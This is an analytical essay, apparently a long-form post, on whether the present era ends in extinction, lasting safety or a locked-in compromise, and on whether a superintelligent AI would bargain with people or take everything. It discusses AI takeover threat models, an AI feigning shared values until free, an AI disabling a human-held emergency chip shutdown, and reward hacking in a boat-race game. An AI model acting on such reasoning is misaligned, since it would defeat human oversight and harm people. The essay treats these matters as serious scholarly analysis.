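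Bostrom is more cautious about lasting safety than those who made later versions of the argument. He notes that a posthuman civilisation could regress, though one might expect that risk to decline once it had spread to other planets. He also describes a view someone might hold, that creating superintelligence is a critical phase. On this view, creating it would carry grave risks, but a civilisation that survived would have superintelligent planning to protect it from then on.

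In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time and drift in space for much longer, but in mid-air it burns fuel quickly and will soon run out. If the pilot throttles back to hover, the rocket stays up a little longer and then crashes. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

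Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, pictured the same idea as a balance beam. Each species wobbles along it until a rival, a change in nature or an asteroid knocks it off. So far 99.9% of species have fallen, all of them to the extinction side. Following Bostrom, Urban puts "species immortality" on the other side, and he thinks superintelligence would probably knock humanity off one way or the other. Past extinctions are evidence that extinction is an attractor, but there is no known example of a species reaching immortality.

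### A model with two exits

Suppose, for illustration, that each year the world has a 0.2% chance of going extinct and a 1% chance of reaching lasting safety, and otherwise stays in between. The chance of leaving this middle state in any year is 1.2%, and extinction accounts for one sixth of that. The average time spent in the middle state is 1/0.012, or about 83 years.

| Years from now | Still in the middle | Extinct | Safe |
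|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| 25 | 74% | 4% | 22% |
| 100 | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 200 | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 17% | 83% |

Under these assumptions the middle is certain to end, but it has a 70% chance of lasting another 30 years and an even chance of lasting 57. A finance ministry that issues 30-year bonds, or a 25-year-old who starts a pension, can reasonably expect to see the plan through in a world much like the present one. If the yearly chances of leaving the middle were a tenth as large, it would last more than 800 years on average.

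The odds of each ending depend only on the ratio between the yearly chances of extinction and lasting safety, while the average wait depends only on their sum. If superintelligence made both chances ten times larger, the present stage would last about 8 years on average, but one sixth of cases would still end in extinction. If it made extinction ten times likelier and safety only five times likelier, the yearly chances would be 2% and 5%. The stage would then last 14 years on average, and 29% of cases would end in extinction. Showing that superintelligence would shorten the present stage therefore doesn't show which outcome it would make more likely.

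In this model, the middle ends when a single shock is large enough to push the world out of it, which is called noise-induced tipping, or N-tipping. Small disturbances don't grow, as they would for a pencil balanced on its tip, and a world that has spent 80 years in the middle is no nearer to an exit than it was at the start. Someone can therefore accept that the middle must end and still reject the view that it is unstable.

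### When "eventually" is too far away to matter

Bostrom writes that unless the chance of breaking out of an endless cycle falls towards zero fast enough, "with probability one the pattern will eventually be broken". The chance falls fast enough only if the yearly chances add up to a finite number over all future time.

Suppose the 1.2% annual chance of leaving the middle halves every 50 years. All the future chances then add up to about 0.87, and the world has a 42% chance of staying in the middle forever. Now suppose the chance is 1.2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the world is certain to leave eventually, but it would still have an 84% chance of being in the middle after a million years. We can therefore prove that the middle must end without learning whether it will end within any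 period that people plan for.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same mathematics to catastrophe alone. They call the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate. If *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future time, the probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

*S* = e^(−*X*)

The probability of long-run survival (*S*) is above zero only if the hazard rate added up over all time (*X*) is finite, so long-run survival requires a world that keeps getting safer. A world that stops developing while its hazard rate is above zero is doomed, even if the rate is low. In one thought experiment, a shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk in any one year might be lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock recurred enough times, one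 of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

In the abstract of a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Their result concerns risk over infinite time, though. A world without technological growth and with a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would still last 10,000 years on average, roughly the time since farming began.

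### Growth that has to stop

Another reason to think the present is temporary is that the economy probably can't keep growing at its current rate for even ten thousand years. Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier made a similar calculation, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, in which the economy doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

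Some readers replied to Karnofsky that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, and *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* answers them at length. In the original essay, he grants that multiple world-size economies per atom are imaginable, but argues that they would require a greater transformation of human life than all of history has brought so far, so they would hardly count as business as usual.

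It is hard to dispute that growth of 2% a year must end, because the number of atoms is limited. It could be followed by stagnation, an explosion of faster growth that soon hits its limits, or collapse. Stagnation is a middle course, however, and the limit on atoms doesn't prevent it from lasting for ever. Output could level off in the year 2500, for example, while people went on voting and paying taxes.

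The argument from atoms also provides little evidence about this century in particular. Another hundred years of 2% growth would make the economy about seven times larger, still far from any physical limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use growing 2.3% a year takes about 1,400 years to reach the sun's entire output. He infers from the number of atoms that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, which leaves about 80 candidates for the century in which growth stops. He relies on the historical acceleration that Roodman measured and on the prospect of AI to single out this one.

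### Whether any future is safe for good

The weakest premise of the two-exit argument is that lasting safety exists. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. The phrase implies that the perils will end, but David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that anyone has given a good reason to think they will.

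He starts with a model in which the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries, which is four if the risk is 20% a century, a figure he uses for pessimists, and 999 if it is 0.1%. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, close to the 0.2% for extinction in the two-exit model. If we remove that model's exit to safety and keep the 0.2%, the middle lasts 500 years on average and always ends in extinction, so the long-run forecast has a single peak at the bad end.

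Thorstad points out that pessimists blame today's risk on powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain what would lower it, and Thorstad examines three possible explanations.

Sagan hoped that humanity would become safe by growing wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the enormous fall in risk that lasting safety requires. He considers one specific form of it, international unity, which should make governments care about everyone's survival and not only their own citizens'. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty.

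Settling other planets would help protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but such natural risks are a small part of the total. By one estimate he cites, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 6 from all causes. Most of the danger comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI. He suggests that a few colonists on Mars would not stop a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth.

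Thorstad takes the economic mechanism more seriously. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk might then rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. But Thorstad objects that an early version of this argument, by Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology.

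Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer him with a new model, in which better technology always raises the hazard rate unless society changes its policy. *A* is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and *x* is the fraction of it that society allows itself. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, with β greater than both α and 1. If α = 1, β = 2, and technology becomes four times as powerful, society can keep the hazard rate constant by halving *x*, and it will still consume twice as much as before. Reducing *x* slightly further lowers the hazard rate. They prove that if extra consumption loses its appeal fast enough as people get richer, a planner who weighs consumption against safety will reduce the hazard rate quickly enough to keep *X* finite, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

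This shows that a time of perils could end without a miracle, but not that ours will. Governments don't act as a single planner, and each would prefer that others pay for safety, a point Thorstad makes against the earlier version. The model also assumes that danger is spread over a long period, during which society gets richer and can respond. If a company builds an unsafe superintelligence next year, society won't yet have the wealth that would have paid for caution.

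Reducing risk now is worth less the longer the perilous period lasts. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two perilous centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk falls to 0.1% a century after the perilous period. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's value if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death every day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

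### Superintelligence as the way to safety

Thorstad sets aside, in a footnote, the possibility that superintelligence might itself end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for his paper. Most believers in the two-exit argument rely on this mechanism, so his criticism does not address their main reason for accepting the argument.

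*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to him on this point by distinguishing state risks, which continue for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from transition risks, which the world faces once. Nuclear war is a state risk because someone may use nuclear weapons in any year that they exist. Building superintelligence may be closer to a transition risk. If it carries a 10% chance of extinction, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and never facing that risk again. If humanity faced the same 10% risk every century, its chance of lasting fifty centuries would be about 0.5%.

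The essay also argues against using a single constant extinction rate when nobody knows the true one. The Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks 0.1% is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be right.

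Uncertainty of this kind lengthens the expected future, but it doesn't make any future permanent. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign "singleton", a superintelligence with a lasting advantage over every competitor, might permanently suppress the other risks. The essay and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, both defend the idea, but their estimates differ by a factor of five or more. The essay puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, while Shulman, in a remark that Rethink Priorities quotes, puts the chance of reaching a similarly robust condition above 50%.

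Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, breaks the AI version of the time of perils hypothesis into 18 premises, including that aligned AI will be capable enough to solve the other existential risks and that it will keep them solved indefinitely. Its researchers don't give a probability for each premise, but they think it is reasonable to have a low credence, perhaps below 1%, that all 18 are true. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 15%. At 80% each, it would be below 2%.

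That calculation makes the two-exit argument look weaker than it is. The researchers say that the premises are not a strict chain and that some may be unnecessary. Others are moral claims about how much a long future is worth, which don't affect whether it would last. The premises are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI able to end the threat of engineered disease could probably reduce the risk of nuclear war too. Still, nobody has shown that safety would be as permanent as extinction, and the gap between 5% and 50% reflects how little anyone knows about this.

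### How a compromise could become permanent

If AI could make safety permanent, it could do the same for many other arrangements. Lock-in is the point at which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

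Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and misinterpret what their founders wanted. A digital institution could avoid these problems. It could keep many copies of its goals and compare them to correct errors. If three copies of a record each had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given digit between checks, a majority vote would get that digit wrong only about three times in a trillion. Written goals still need interpretation, so the institution could also store AI systems that understand what the founders meant, and consult those systems about new cases. Its staff would also be AIs, which would not age and could check each other's work. If one drifted, the institution could restore an earlier version of it.

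Besides preserving its goals, the institution needs enough power to stop rivals from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself, without one country or company having to conquer the others first.

An institution created by agreement could enforce the agreement's terms. It might guarantee humans and AIs fixed shares of resources, or keep several rival states within their borders. Such a compromise would be as durable as any singleton. Suppose the 1% yearly chance of lasting safety in the two-exit model consists of a 0.3% chance of a locked-in compromise and a 0.7% chance of other forms of lasting safety. Compromises would then make up a quarter of all permanent outcomes. The world could also stop between the extremes in a surveillance state, which Bostrom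 allowed as a possible lasting plateau.

The two-exit argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the balance beam suggests. Its exits are extinction and durability, but a durable civilisation could be wonderful, dreadful or mediocre. To conclude that only the extremes last, we would also need a reason to think that compromises are harder to lock in than other arrangements.

A lasting compromise needs an enforcing institution that stays stronger than every party it restrains, including AIs that keep improving. The institution must therefore improve its own AIs without changing their goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. A dictator who locks in a regime faces the same technical problem, but a compromise may be harder to achieve because the parties must also agree on terms while each is still strong enough to refuse a bad deal.

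That period could be short. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins in the next ten years at more than one in three, and predicts that many new means of making institutions last would then arrive in quick succession. It gives the example of rival owners dividing up star systems. They might trade afterwards, but the first allocation would still have an extremely strong influence on the final one, so anyone too weak to claim a share at the start would probably never get much.

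## Whether a superintelligent AI would take everything or accept a share

A compromise can become permanent only if the stronger party first agrees to one. Many people who expect an extreme outcome think a superintelligence would have no reason to agree. Their argument has four premises: one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, gets far ahead of everyone else; more resources always help it achieve its goals; those goals leave out what people value; and nobody can hold it to a bargain. If all four are true, the AI takes everything and has no use for us. If one is false, people might keep a share, though its size and how long it lasts depend on which premise is false.

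### How big a lead would have to be

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether anyone gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, depends largely on timing. If two AI projects are six months apart and the step from human-level to vastly superhuman ability takes a week, the leader completes it before the other project begins it. If the step takes ten years, both projects spend most of the decade at similar levels, and neither can ignore the other.

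*The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to expect AI to move quickly from human-level ability to well beyond it. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In Go, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Another program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and overtook every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and MIRI adds that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips.

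Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and lose nothing from its mistakes. An AI can't practise overthrowing governments that way. A technical lead also doesn't always bring dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not conquer the world. Bostrom answers that human leaders dislike risk, are often satisfied with enough, and need many other people to cooperate, while an AI might have none of these restraints. His answer relies on an assumption about the AI's goals as well as on its technical lead.

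AI also depends on people for nearly everything physical. In a 2023 essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list what machines would have to run by themselves before an AI could do without people, including mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the laying of internet cables. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon stop working. Richards and colleagues think cooperation is far more likely than competition, and that each step towards full automation will give people a chance to intervene. But dependence gives an AI a reason to cooperate only for as long as it needs people. An AI that expected full automation in 20 years could cooperate until then while helping to build the automation.

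### Goals that no amount satisfies

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) explains why goals that sound compatible can still conflict. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy in a world of red cubes. But both projects need energy, and energy used for one can't be used for the other. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal could compete with people for land, power and chips in the same way.

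She objects that this reasoning fully applies only to a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of how good the world is. No physical machine can do all the calculation this would take, so real systems only approximate it, some much more closely than others. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, and a cleverer one might also open and close the windows, but only a system very close to a true maximiser would build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature.

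Buyers may not want AI systems that are near-perfect maximisers. If such a system does enormous damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, weaker versions should do less damage, and customers would notice. Grace compares this with employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A goal can also be too short-term to be dangerous. For example, a player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources.

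Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI might find extra resources and freedom useful, depending on its objective and the constraints around it.

An AI that always wants more resources might still accept a share rather than risk losing everything. Suppose it can keep half of all resources for certain, or fight for the whole and lose everything if it fails. If its goal is to make as many copies of something as possible, the whole is worth twice as much as half, and it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. If half of all resources already achieves 99% of what it wants, it should fight only if its chance is above 99%. Always wanting more therefore doesn't rule out a compromise by itself, but it does when combined with an overwhelming lead, because an AI that is certain to win risks nothing by fighting for the last 1%.

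Grace's objections give reason to think that any particular AI is less likely to try to take over. They are less reassuring about a world with many AIs, where a single maximiser could take over if none of the others could stop it.

### How near a miss can be

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. He suggests that if someone listed everything people care about but forgot boredom, the ideal future according to that list might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace answers that people make this kind of mistake when they write a list from memory. A child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never does. People's values also differ, and few of us would call a future worthless because somebody else's values had shaped it. A future shaped by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse.

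One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical examples, whereas an AI that pursues a goal looks for whatever scores highest, and errors in the measure do the most harm among the highest-scoring options. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing video game that rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a small lagoon and hit the same balloons over and over.

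The other weakness is that an AI could know what people value without wanting it. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. She thinks the gap between an AI's values and ours could be very small if developers avoid creating such systems, but nobody yet knows how to be sure of avoiding them.

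### The cost of leaving people alone

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. An AI that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us the Earth, so perhaps it would spare us even if we couldn't resist. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would still need a reason to give up even that little. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and billionaires don't send $77 to every stranger who asks. He expects that nothing in the AI's goals would make it want people to survive.

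Christiano agrees that the AI would need a motive to spare humanity but argues that the motive could be very weak. If sparing humanity took less than a billionth of all available resources, an AI that gave human survival even a millionth of its total concern would let people live. People care a little about many things, and an AI that learned from human writing might do the same. He still worries that an AI that would rather not kill people might do so anyway while taking power, or to remove a threat.

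The AI would give up more by sparing people if they could threaten it. Suppose that leaving them free gives them a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the AI, for example by building a rival. The AI would then expect to lose a thousandth of everything it hopes for, about two million times what it would lose by leaving them the sunlight. If only a millionth of its concern were for people, that would not be enough for it to accept the loss.

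An AI with slight concern for humans could take control with less harm to them by disarming people instead of killing them. Such concern therefore makes survival more likely, but it raises the chance of a compromise much less, because people who live on a reserve at an AI's discretion have no share of control. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of influence as an existential outcome even if people survive and are materially well off.

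What happens to a weaker species depends a great deal on whether a stronger one has a use for the place where it lives. Some critics take comfort from the way other species live alongside us. We could probably exterminate jellyfish if we made it a priority, but we mostly just swim somewhere else, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Farmers are usually just as indifferent to the animals in a rainforest, but they clear it because they want the land.

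### What each side could win by fighting

An AI that didn't care about people might still accept a share if it would lose more than it gained by taking the rest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied the same problem between states, asking why rational leaders ever fight when war destroys things both sides want. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting.

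Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide. If they fight, the winner gets all 100, but each side loses 10 to the fighting. At even odds, each side can expect an average of 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives both sides at least 40 is at least as good for each as fighting, so the AI's share can settle anywhere from 40 to 60. The table repeats the calculation for other odds.

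| AI's chance of winning | Value of fighting to the AI | Value of fighting to humans | AI's share in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 80% | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| 95% | 85 | −5 | 85 to 100 |

A peaceful split exists in every row, although both sides want as much as they can get. Unequal strength changes the terms of the split but doesn't cause a war. An AI that had always had a 95% chance of winning a war would take at least 85 in a peaceful split.

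Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is private information. Suppose the AI's true chance of winning is 80%, but people believe it is 50%. The AI won't accept less than 70, and people won't let it have more than 60. The AI could tell people how strong it is, but a weaker AI would make the same claim to get a better deal, so people have little reason to believe it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

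He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes, such as a throne, are impossible to divide. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. Two princes could avoid a war by tossing a coin for the throne, but only if the loser accepted the result.

*The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) adds the resources needed to keep the peace to the list of reasons for war. If humans and the AI each had to spend 12 of 100 units guarding against the other, only 76 would be left to divide, and no split would give both sides the 40 they could expect from fighting.

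### Why a change in the odds breaks the deal

Now suppose the odds are even today, but the AI is improving so quickly that its chance of winning will soon be 95%. From then on, people can hope for at most 15, because the AI could get 85 by fighting. Fighting today is worth 40 to them, so they should fight before the odds change.

The AI would much rather people didn't attack, since it also expects only 40 from a war today. A permanent split of 55 for the AI and 45 for people would be better for both, and the AI could sincerely offer it. But once the AI is stronger, it will be able to get at least 85, and nothing will stop it from demanding new terms. Fearon argues that preventive wars between rational states come from this inability to make a binding promise rather than from the growth in power itself. Even an AI that wasn't greedy and fully intended to keep its word would face the same attack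 if people couldn't be sure of its intentions.

If the AI's chance of winning rises only to 70%, the settlement holds, because people can still get up to 40 afterwards, which is as much as they would get by fighting now. In this model, a sudden shift breaks the settlement when it moves the odds by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, which here are 20 points out of 100.

A compromise between human groups, such as governments, faces the same danger as one between people and AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, because its rivals may prefer to attack while they still can.

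People might also fail to fight when they would gain by fighting. The model treats humanity as a single player, but the company that owns the AI may be earning billions from it, and everyone else may not know how fast it is improving. The odds would then shift without a war, and the human share would fall to 15 or less.

An enforcer stronger than both sides would make the AI's promise binding, and a permanent compromise would need one anyway. Without an enforcer, people could keep control of something the AI would lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI badly but do people only modest harm. If this raised the AI's losses from fighting from 10 to 50, war would be worth only 45 to it even with a 95% chance of winning, and people could demand up to 55. But the system would work only if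 the AI couldn't disable it first, and a superintelligence might be able to.

Several AIs with different goals could also protect people by checking one another. If an AI that attacked people also risked a fight with the other AIs, its chance of winning might never rise above 70%. But the AIs might instead agree to divide the human share among themselves. Having many AIs would not be enough by itself, because coordinated copies of a system with identical goals act as a single decision-maker, as Salib and Goldstein note.

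Slower change gives the AI time to compensate people in advance for a smaller share later. Suppose people care about the next 50 years and there are 100 units to divide each year. The AI lets people have all 100 until its odds of winning a fight jump to 95%, and then lets them have 15 a year. If the jump comes after one year, people average 16.7 units a year, far below the 40 they could expect from fighting. If it comes after 15 years, they average 40.5, so peace is slightly better for them. The AI also gains, since it averages 59.5 instead of the 40 it could expect from fighting.

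A gradual shift in the odds can keep the peace in the same way. If the odds move by one point a year and people value each year 2% less than the one before, the AI can always offer enough this year to make waiting as good as fighting. But by the time the odds reach 95%, people can again hope for at most 15, even though they would not have gained by fighting in any earlier year. Slow change prevents the war, but it may still lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without a sudden takeover.

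### Turning one war into many small trades

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a solution based on ordinary commercial law. They are mainly concerned with AIs of "moderate power", which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of defeating people. If an AI could reliably overpower humanity, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, and they think "we are dead either way", whether or not AIs have legal rights.

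The table below shows the payoffs used for moderate AIs under today's law. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

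The law helps to create these incentives. An AI is its owner's property. If it spends computing power on its own goals, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner. Threats of punishment won't deter an AI that expects to be deleted anyway.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving AIs a right not to be deleted can make obeying better for them than attacking, but this depends on the payoffs. With the right, when humans exploit AIs that obey them, the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, instead of 0 and 5,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer works, because the AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, which adds up to more than the 3,999 available. Humans would also always be tempted to take the right back, since everything it gives to AIs comes out of the human share.

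They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, such as some computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 units per trade, so after 1,667 trades its total passes the 5,000 units that a successful attack would bring.

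This result holds only if the last trade counts as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but discounting could defeat the argument altogether. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end, perhaps because of a surprise attack, each side can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 however patient the traders are. Trade is worth more than a successful attack only if that chance is below 0.06% per trade.

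Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If future trades are worth 5,001 in total, a side should keep trading only if it is 99.9% sure that the other side will too. If they are worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sacrifice that signals humans mean to cooperate.

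Some evidence from human conflicts supports them. They cite a review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. All of this is weak evidence about a trading partner that might become far more powerful within a few years.

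Trade could even speed up the shift in power, because AIs could spend their earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight and to keep their activities private. They would also attach duties, such as reporting to regulators, to the rights they grant. Their plan depends on people being able to limit the same shift in power that breaks Fearon's bargain, even as the AIs grow richer.

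### What people would still have to sell

Repeated trade can keep the peace only while people have something that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even after AIs are better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was short of computing power might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. The gains from trade could grow as AIs become more capable, because each hour of chip time would be worth more.

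This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy were the bottleneck, an AI that could do people's work with less energy than they use would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also explains only why trading is better than not trading, but a strong enough AI could take what people own instead. Alice saves $200 each year by hiring Betty. If Betty's office were worth $250 a year to Alice, and nobody could stop Alice from seizing it, she would do better to throw Betty out, even though Betty would still have a comparative advantage in tax returns. A more capable AI might gain more from human work, but it could also make better use of the land and power stations that people occupy, and no economic law ensures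 that the gain from human work stays larger than the gain from taking those resources.

People whose work no longer earned anything could still live on rent and dividends, but only for as long as someone was willing and able to enforce their property rights against the AIs.

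## Whether markets, courts and elections would survive

People who depended on their property rights in a world with superintelligence would need today's institutions to last. Those institutions could keep their form, with judges still sitting and elections still held on schedule, but lose their function if courts no longer restrained the powerful and elections no longer removed bad governments. The human share, meaning the portion of the world's resources and decisions that belongs to people, could shrink even if courts and elections worked as before. For example, a country could vote every four years for politicians who sign whatever laws an AI drafts, or its courts could faithfully enforce every contract in an economy where people own almost nothing.

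Of the two main versions of the persistence view, Narayanan and Kapoor's relies on AI spreading slowly, while Goldstein and Salib's defends markets and democracy even in a world that AI has transformed.

### A technology that spreads slowly

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor split technological progress into stages, each with its own maximum speed. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies then build products from those methods, and people and organisations adopt the products. Adoption can require new habits, job descriptions and laws. A sudden breakthrough in methods doesn't speed up the later stages.

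Building a dependable product takes a long time when mistakes can do serious damage. Unlike a program that practises Go against itself, a self-driving car has to learn on real roads. Better software allows more driving, and more driving yields better data, but this loop took more than two decades because engineers can't let cars learn by crashing. Much of the knowledge in a firm is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

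Adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most rely on simple statistics that are decades old. The software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Adoption can also be slow when safety isn't the obstacle. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

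The other half of the argument is a distinction between capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change the world. People today have almost the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but are vastly more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and they expect people who use AI to keep up with AI alone at most kinds of work. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, so they concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power. They propose ordinary methods from engineering and computer security: audits before anyone relies on a system, circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and access limited to what each program's task requires. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do.

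They also expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that this didn't happen with social media, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly. A gradual loss of human influence would probably resemble the harms of social media more than a car crash.

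Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast that institutions will have decades to adapt. They leave military AI out of their analysis, regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and write that they don't know what will come after the world they describe. Their analysis gives little reason to think that those institutions could withstand a superintelligence if one arrived sooner.

### How fast people have adopted AI

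*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but one study it cites found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people started using a chatbot without waiting for their institution to buy and test one.

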